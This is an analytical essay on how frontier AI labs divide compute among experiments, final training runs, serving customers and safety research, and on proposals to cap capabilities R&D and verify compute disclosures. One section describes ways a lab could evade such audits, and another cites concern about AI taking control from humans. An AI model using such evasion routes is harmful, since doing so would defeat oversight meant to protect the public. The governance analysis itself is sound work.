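Meta's figures from 2021 are an early example of a company-wide breakdown. *Carbon Connect* (2024) summarises them as 30% of AI energy for data processing, 30% for training and 40% for inference. Training is a single category, so the summary doesn't show how much went to experiments. Leaving data processing aside, experiments used at most 30% of the total energy. A company that mainly retrains established models on new data, for example to rank posts or adverts, would probably spend a modest share on experiments, because the training keeps a product up to date and the design can stay the same for many runs. Measuring in energy rather than money also gives experiments less weight,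 because chips use less power while idle between runs.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu also asked whether the differences between companies fit what they call catch-up growth. A frontier lab has many plausible ideas and must run experiments to find out which ones work at scale. A follower can learn this from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models, or train on those models' outputs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. A follower should therefore need fewer experiments, and final runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute.

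MiniMax seems to fit the hypothesis. Its published share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on them. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which counts against the hypothesis. There is very weak evidence that Z.ai also trained on Claude's outputs, because its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight, since GLM-5 could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

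Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially with such wide ranges. OpenAI's share could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. MiniMax's share is about 18% when the full twelve months of spending are counted, and much of its lead comes from one video model whose cost is very uncertain. The spending periods also differ, and the release date of one large model, such as GPT-4.5, can change a company's share whether or not the company copies others.

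The open projects don't show a clear pattern either. Final runs took 17.8% of the compute for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and under 4% for Kyutai's Moshi, even though both organisations have far less compute than the frontier labs and can draw on published research. But both do research partly for its own sake, so they may run experiments that a company trying to catch up would skip.

The final-run share is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because copying can make final runs cheaper too. Suppose a frontier lab spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run. A follower that learns from the lab's work might spend only $45 million on experiments, and training on the outputs of the lab's model might also cut its final run to $5 million. The follower would spend half as much in total, but its final-run share would still be 10%. Comparing how much experiment compute different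 labs needed to reach the same performance would be more informative, but it would require a separate spending figure for each model.

### The cost of copying a frontier model

If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, a competitor who knew exactly what to do could in principle reproduce the result for a tenth of the original cost. For OpenAI's releases, that would be about $480 million instead of $5 billion.

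Actual followers spend much more than their final runs cost. At the published shares, MiniMax spent $4.40 on R&D compute for every dollar of final training, and Z.ai spent $8.10. At those ratios, developing models with final runs as expensive as OpenAI's would cost between $2.1 billion and $3.9 billion. That range probably overstates the cost of pure copying, because both companies also test their own ideas.

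Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives several reasons why followers still have to pay for experiments. They must work out the details that the frontier lab didn't publish. A small team of academics took up to seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Even a follower that knew the whole method on the day of a release might need another three months for the training run, during which the frontier lab would keep improving its models. Frontier labs can also learn from their followers, especially from those that publish their models.

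Training on a stronger model's outputs probably saves the most. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model are enough to pass on much of its ability to another model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. But smaller models gain less of the ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Companies that want models to reason well across many kinds of task probably also need to run their own large-scale RL, which requires suitable tasks and scoring procedures.

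The article tentatively concludes that this kind of copying reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

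## How research competes with serving customers for compute

Frontier labs spend far more on compute than MiniMax or Z.ai, partly because they serve far more customers. Most chips can be used either to run experiments or to serve customers, so using them for one leaves less compute for the other. Financial accounts give a rough idea of how OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their compute since 2024, though neither company's accounts give the split directly.

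### OpenAI's move towards customers

According to press figures used by Epoch AI, R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Total spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion that year to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that R&D and inference each took about half of the 2025 total. That would mean R&D's share fell even though spending on it rose from $5 billion to between $8 billion and $9 billion, while spending on inference at least quadrupled.

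The leaked audited accounts that Zitron reported suggest that research kept more than half.

| Cost | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
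| Total | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | $17.2 billion |

The R&D line includes salaries and the shares OpenAI gives its staff, so the totals for the two years are a poor measure of spending on chips. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, then its main cloud supplier, are a better measure. R&D made up 62% of these payments, and Zitron believes this part mostly paid for training models. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gives a similar split, with inference at 40% of OpenAI's compute.

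However, the payments to Microsoft alone exceed the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on all its cloud compute, so some of that money may have paid for other things. The investor documents for 2024 listed a $700 million payment to Microsoft separately from training and inference. If that payment grew in line with revenue, it came to about $2.5 billion in 2025, and R&D's share of the remaining bill was 72%.

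Another possible reason is that the audited costs include compute that OpenAI did not pay for in cash. *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, lists Microsoft compute credits among the company's non-cash costs. Press figures for cloud spending may leave these credits out.

The inference figures don't match the accounts either. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, about $0.9 billion more than the entire audited cost of revenue. As in 2024, OpenAI may have recorded some inference under other headings. Most people use the free version of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025), and a company could treat the compute that serves them as a marketing cost. But only $527 million of the Microsoft payments fell under sales and marketing. If the missing $0.9 billion was recorded under R&D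 instead, taking it out would lower R&D's share of the Microsoft bill from 62% to 56%.

R&D therefore accounted for between half and just over 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. The share probably fell from 2024, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference that year. That would leave 72% for R&D, but the two forecasts may come from different dates, and the inference projection already looks low. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $40 billion in July 2026. If inference still cost as much per dollar of revenue as in 2025, it would total about $26 billion a year, leaving about half of the $50 billion for R&D.

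Demand has exceeded OpenAI's forecasts before. Its 2025 revenue was $13 billion, against an internal target of $10 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

### What Anthropic's filing leaves open

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. The same press report put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, serving customers would have cost $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI treats as inference compute. R&D would then have taken 60% of the $6.8 billion total. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, and the revenue figure was a projection from December 2025. The true R&D share may have been higher, because serving customers involves some costs other than chips.

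Better figures for the total became available in October 2026, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares on an American stock exchange. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter. The total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

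These figures combine the costs of research and serving customers in a single expense, so they do not show how Anthropic divides its compute. OpenAI's accounts separate costs by purpose but mix compute with salaries. Anthropic has also published a snapshot of its compute allocation, which the next section covers.

The $4.1 billion for training is a leaked figure and the total in the filing comes from official accounts, so the two may not cover the same things. The leaked figure may leave out research that Anthropic doesn't call training, and the total includes infrastructure other than chips. If compute and infrastructure cost $2.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a plausible amount given the quarters on either side, the total for the year would be about $7.3 billion and the R&D share 56%. The difference between 56% and 60% could come entirely from what each figure includes.

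The quarterly figures limit the possible split between research and serving customers. If serving customers had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, it would have cost $7 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute expense. Compute for customers cost at most 48 cents per dollar, even if none went to research. Anthropic must therefore have raised its prices, served customers more efficiently, or both.

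The table below shows how much compute was left for R&D at three possible gross margins. The calculation counts the whole cost of serving customers as compute and uses the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Left for R&D at 60% margin | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.5 billion (44%) | $1.9 billion (58%) | $2.4 billion (72%) |
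| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.0 billion (17%) | $2.1 billion (38%) | $3.3 billion (59%) |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $9.9 billion | $3.1 billion (32%) | $4.8 billion (49%) | $6.5 billion (66%) |

In the second quarter, a margin of 80% would leave more than three times as much for R&D as a margin of 60%. At any constant margin, research's share of compute fell that quarter, because revenue grew about two and a half times and compute spending only 1.7 times. At a 60% margin, the amount left for R&D would have fallen by a third, even though Anthropic was buying compute faster than ever. Part of this decline reversed in the third quarter, because compute spending grew faster than revenue.

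A rising margin could have kept serving customers from reducing R&D's share of compute. If the margin rose from 60% in the first quarter to 80% in the second, R&D's share would have increased from 44% to 59%.

### How chips move between research and customers

A lab cannot quickly change its total compute because data centres take a long time to build and labs sign contracts years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Its contracts for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 last one to twenty years. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. His figure could be higher because it also includes up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic.

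Some of these commitments begin well after Anthropic signed them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* mentions a twenty-year lease on a site in Kentucky that will deliver about 401 megawatts during 2027 and 2028. The company therefore has to guess years in advance how much compute its customers and researchers will want.

A long-term contract for chips can leave a lab free to divide them between research and serving customers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's chips "to train and run its Claude models". If customer demand is lower than expected, Anthropic still has to pay, but its researchers can use the spare chips. If demand is higher, it can move chips from research to customers, limit how much customers use, or rent more at short notice.

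In spring 2026, labs limited how much customers could use their models. Demand exceeded supply even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) describes heavy users who reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their workdays around peak hours. These limits suggest that labs were unwilling to give customers every available chip, although the limits could also have been a way to sell more expensive subscriptions.

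Renting compute at short notice is expensive. Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 times in the third. Sacra reports that the company blamed this mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term compute. If all of that spending fell in the third quarter, it was about half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure expense.

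Competition can also pull resources away from research. Fortune reported that after Google's Gemini did better on benchmarks in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and redirected internal resources to ChatGPT. 财联社 adds that OpenAI soon shelved several expensive side projects, including the video generator Sora. Neither account gives the number of chips involved. Some of the compute may have stayed within R&D, since improving ChatGPT requires experiments and training as well as serving capacity.

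When customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the compute but may not control it, so it may be unable to give those chips to researchers. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch started from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid these companies as their share of revenue. At plausible revenue-sharing rates, that implies roughly $1 billion of sales through the clouds, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Inference used less than half of Anthropic's compute, so these sales used around a tenth.

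Hardware also affects how easily a lab can shift compute between research and customers. A large pre-training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, while customer requests can go to many smaller sites. A lab can therefore turn a training cluster over to customers more easily than it can assemble one from scattered servers, though those servers can still run small experiments or generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini describes software the company built to assign work to these chips, and quotes its statement that this took "years of significant investment".

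Researchers increasingly use inference themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This internal inference takes capacity from both customers and experiments.

Labs also rent chips to one another. In May 2026, Epoch AI described an agreement under which Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using. xAI, now part of SpaceX, gave up current capacity while planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

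Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for compute from Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If that paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with the roughly $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. The true price is lower because the deal also covers Colossus 2 chips, but Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium. A price that high gives the owner a strong reason to rent out chips instead of using them for its own experiments.

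Google rents chips to Anthropic, which makes them unavailable to Google DeepMind, and it also rents capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that suppliers who also compete with it could "prioritize their own compute needs". One lab's research can therefore compete for chips with another lab's customers.

### What the growth in spending shows

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and its spending in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times as much. Based on press figures, Anthropic's spending grew nearly sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier.

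These rates describe total spending, and R&D compute can grow at a very different rate:

growth in R&D compute = growth in total compute × (R&D share after / R&D share before)

OpenAI's total compute grew 2.4-fold in 2025. If R&D's share fell from 74% to 50%, R&D compute grew 1.6-fold. If Anthropic's total compute grew fourfold from a year in which R&D took 60%, its R&D compute would grow 2.7-fold with a drop in R&D's share to 40%, or 4.7-fold with a rise to 70%.

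Anthropic's revenue suggests that serving customers may have taken a larger share of its compute growth in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Compute spending grew much more slowly. But labs can serve more customers per unit of compute as software and hardware improve. *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work.

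*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more R&D compute, because researchers need chips to test which ideas work. This is a reason to want more research chips, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic chose them over more chips for customers when it was short of both.

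Spending and computing power also grow at different rates. OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents more than quadrupled during 2025, while its spending rose 2.4-fold. Anthropic's capacity rose almost sixfold and its spending 2.7-fold. Newer chips do more work per dollar, and capacity that arrives late in a year adds little to that year's spending. But in May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. If a lab paid that increase on all its chips, four times the spending would buy only about three times the chip-hours.

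Neither lab can outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI estimates that the two together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Well before the two labs used all the world's chips, each would find it harder to give researchers more compute without taking it from customers.

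## What labs report about their own compute allocation

Outsiders usually have to use accounts and leaks to work out how a lab divides its compute. In September 2026, Anthropic published some figures of its own, but they only show how much of its R&D compute went to safety research.

### Anthropic's snapshot

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, which would require evidence that outsiders can check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

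Safety research took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Within the R&D that AI itself carried out, the safety share was about 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the same 6% but describes the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute. IT之家's account is more detailed and came out within a day of the release, so it is probably right. If so, AI-driven work used at most about half of R&D compute, because otherwise the safety research within it would exceed 6% of the total.

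Anthropic classified jobs cautiously and did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research. The 6% also excludes safety classifiers, the models that check for misuse. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor measure of the effort spent on it.

The company measured automation with a more elaborate method. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and had Claude investigate how much of each task AI performed. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of R&D work in August. But the index counts tasks rather than chip-hours, and the two can differ greatly because a training run that takes an engineer an afternoon to launch may occupy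 thousands of chips for months.

Neither compute percentage separates experiments from final training runs. The remaining 94% would include both a final run for a new Claude model and thousands of small trials. The snapshot therefore can't confirm or refute the estimates that final runs take 10% to 25% of R&D compute. The percentages also don't show how much compute went to serving customers, since both are shares of R&D compute alone.

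The financial accounts remain the best evidence of R&D's share of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. If compute were the only cost of serving customers, the gross margin would be at least 82%, about twice the 40% reported for 2025. Such a large improvement is possible, but it makes two thirds look like a high estimate of R&D's share.

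If R&D took between a third and two thirds of Anthropic's compute in July, safety research took 2–4% of the total. At the company's rate of spending that quarter, that share cost roughly $15 million to $30 million a week.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. If safety research uses 6 of every 100 R&D chips and a large final run uses 40, the safety share rises to 10% when the run ends and the lab moves those 40 chips to serving customers, although safety researchers have no more chips than before. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate on a slowdown. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like these, with access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

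*Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a third-party digest of an interview, reports Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that the company always keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. The size of that minimum is unknown, so it doesn't narrow the estimates, but it suggests that researchers get more than what is left after serving customers.

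### What other labs publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown. Epoch AI still has to estimate their compute use from the outside, as it does for Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, which shows how fast its compute has grown but not how the company uses it.

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, suggests that, as a simpler start, companies should publish how much compute they used to train each model. They already know the figure and could release it immediately. She notes that Sam Altman has said OpenAI wants to be "extremely transparent", and Amodei has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

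Outsiders would learn more about the split between experiments and final runs from a published FLOP count for GPT-4.5 than from Anthropic's snapshot. Most of the uncertainty about OpenAI's 2024 split comes from the cost of GPT-4.5, and a FLOP count would reduce that uncertainty considerably. Analysts would still need a utilisation rate, a price and a reliable total for R&D compute.

### How verified disclosures would work

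*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much fuller system called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Dean and Larsen wrote the paper for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development.

The company first logs the chip-hours, chip type, time and user for every job it runs. For an R&D job, it also records the code and datasets, any jobs or agents that the job started, and the agent that launched it, if there was one. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps the inference transcript unless the customer's contract forbids this.

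The company then converts the chip-hours of its various chip types into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work means anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

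Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates the error and gives the conversion rates between chips. Without those rates, it could put its capabilities work on the chips that count for least. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be in the sample. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

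Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move later to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Even then, executives could lie, or staff could mislead their own leaders. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them internally.

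Two invented allocations illustrate the result, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down. No lab has reported these numbers.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
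| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. In the full-speed example, non-capabilities work is about 6% of R&D, the same as the safety share in Anthropic's snapshot.

The published shares would not show how a lab divides its compute between experiments and final runs, because capabilities R&D includes both. The underlying log would record the code, data and chip-hours of every R&D job, so an auditor with access to it could add up the chip-hours for the jobs that led to a released model and calculate the final-run share.

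### Jobs that are hard to classify

Compute used by coding agents is hard to classify. When an agent launches an experiment, the log links the two. But an employee may use the same agent to plan an experiment and to repair the billing system, and only the first task is capabilities work. Telling such tasks apart requires judging each one from its transcript, and a large lab's agents produce far too many transcripts for people to read.

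A lab's researchers can also use another company's model. That company would report the compute as serving customers, and the lab might not report it at all. Dean and Larsen list the use of external compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone explicitly lying.

Customer data causes a similar problem. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, describes how a lab could get around a limit on research by having an outside company generate training data or reinforcement-learning rollouts with the lab's own model. The outside company would pay as a customer and send back the best results. A lab could also train on its logs of customer conversations. These earlier proposals would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen would instead count customer use that feeds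 into training towards the capabilities total. But if a lab decided in June to train on conversations from January, it would have to correct its January disclosures, which would have been too low.

Safety work that also improves capabilities is even harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Anthropic excludes such work from the safety side, as do Dean and Larsen, so their safety shares are low estimates. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend this approach for any rule meant to slow AI development. They argue that wrongly counting harmless work as capabilities work does less damage than leaving real capabilities work outside the limit. They would also spend little effort classifying activities that need hardly any compute, since misclassifying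 those barely changes the total.

The simplest definition would count everything a lab does as capabilities work, and it would be very hard to game. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want labs to have compute for safety research and for customers. They also think outside access to models spreads power and information. If their own definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

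The AI Futures Project's earlier proposals don't depend on judging researchers' intentions. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. It could still use that compute for capabilities research, but competitors would share the benefit of work it alone had paid for. However, labs might keep their best models and code out of safety research to avoid leaking them, which could make the research less relevant. The minimum would therefore start at about 5% and rise, perhaps to 25%, if the arrangement produced safety progress without much capabilities progress.

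Counting idle chips affects every percentage. Dean and Larsen include them in the total, covering spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In the full-speed example, leaving out idle chips would raise the capabilities total from 66% to 71%. A company facing a limit would therefore have a reason to include as many idle chips as possible, to make its capabilities share look smaller. Chips that wait for other chips in the middle of a job presumably count as busy, since the log records chip-hours rather than operations.

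The auditor must also find any compute missing from the log. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development depends on this, including plans that don't mention compute. For instance, a ban on using the newest models for research fails if a company can run them on chips that nobody is monitoring. Lifland describes his confidence in these arguments as medium.

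Dean and Larsen believe their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat during one. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% despite those incentives. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than it reported.

### A cap on capabilities research

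Disclosures alone don't slow AI development, so the second part of Larsen and Dean's proposal moves compute from capabilities R&D to customers and safety research. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control from humans, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

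Capping the percentage of compute used for capabilities might delay progress by about a year. Cutting that share from 66% to 15% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a company would return to its old amount of capabilities compute after about 13 months. It would then remain about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. This calculation ignores changes in chip prices and in the amount of work that AI does. Slower growth in total compute would make the delay longer.

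The cap could affect experiments much more than final runs. Suppose a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities R&D and a tenth of that, 6.6% of the total, for final runs. If it kept its final runs at full size under a 15% cap, it would have only 8.4% of its compute left for experiments, about a seventh of what it used before. If final runs instead took a quarter of capabilities R&D compute, they would use 16.5% of the total and exceed the cap on their own.

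Whether the cap should mainly reduce experiments depends on its purpose. Lifland warns against delaying only the training runs, because researchers would keep improving algorithms in the meantime and the company could use all those improvements at once when regulators approved the next run. Others could also steal the improvements before then. Tadepalli likewise sees the role of R&D compute in Anthropic's recent progress as a reason to favour rules that restrict such compute.

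The AI Futures Project pointed out that the fixed percentages in its earlier proposals gain most of their extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak, even though time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. The organisation would prefer to limit the estimated risk from each company, but this would require competent assessors who could resist pressure from companies and governments.

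The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather restrict which models a company may use internally than how much compute it spends on research. One such restriction is a deployment lag, under which researchers may only use models that are at least several months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a reply posted from the accounts of Lifland and Dean, argues that caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows development immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long run, so the reply favours combining them if that is politically feasible. If only one is feasible, it recommends that one, since the difference between them is small.

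Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In his economic model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe without cutting customer services beyond a limit or delaying any capability past a deadline. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also leaves the world exposed to risk for longer at each stage and postpones the better services that more advanced AI would bring. If those services are valuable enough, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less.

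Under Gan's baseline assumptions, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% or, with a lower initial risk, from 25% to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research does at most one percentage point better. This seems to contradict Dean and Larsen, whose example more than doubles the share for customers, but Gan's deadlines rule out the long delay that is the main purpose of their cap. The percentages also depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

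In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that people support slowing AI development without agreeing on what this would involve, and he considers many of the available mechanisms flawed. He still wants people to develop better ones now, because he expects governments to attempt a slowdown soon and to use a flawed method if they have nothing better.

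## Why final training runs take a small share

A lab with a fixed number of research chips can train a bigger model or run more experiments first. A bigger run improves one model directly. Experiments help the lab find better designs and data, which let a run of the same size produce a stronger model. The lab can also reuse those findings in later models.

If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, a lab could double their compute by cutting the compute for experiments by only a ninth. That looks like a good trade, yet labs don't make it, so something besides the value of experiments must limit how large a final run can usefully be.

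A single run's share of a year's R&D compute is the product of two fractions:

share = fraction of research chips used × fraction of the year

OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, enough to pay for about 270,000 H100s all year at $2.12 an hour. GPT-4.5's training run used about 63,000 H100s, just under a quarter of that number, for a third of the year, or roughly 8% of the total. The run would have needed many more chips or much more time to take a large share.

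### Why labs experiment first

Researchers have far more ideas than a lab could test at full size. They therefore test them on a ladder of increasing sizes and drop most of them at each step. In this invented example, each step uses as much compute as the final run:

| Size of each trial, compared with the final run | Ideas tested | Total compute, in final runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
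| 1/100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 |
| Full size | 1 | 1 |

The final run takes a quarter of the total. If each idea needs three trials, perhaps because it works only with the right settings, the experiments use nine times as much compute as the final run, and the final run's share falls to a tenth. No frontier lab has published its ladder, but an ordinary amount of testing is enough to produce shares like those estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

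Small trials are useful only if the lab can predict from them what will happen at full size. Researchers plot the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, against training compute and extend the curve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A common form of the curve is

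loss = floor + k × (training compute)^(−a)

The floor is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and k and a are numbers that researchers fit to the trials.

A small error in the estimated slope can greatly increase the compute a run needs when a lab extrapolates far beyond its trials. Suppose a lab's trials go up to 10²³ FLOP and suggest that each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above the floor. If the true figure is 18%, a run planned at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 2.4 times as much compute to reach the predicted loss. If the trials went up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the same error beyond that point would raise the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3. A trial of that size uses a tenth of the final run's compute, so a large de-risking run can easily save more compute than it uses. Large trials also help with methods that are only beneficial at large scale, which Davidson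 (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

Ted Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, which studies how to turn compute into better models. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he says useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. He also warns that "running a controlled experiment is hard" because too many things change at once. Some experiments are therefore inconclusive, and the lab has to run more.

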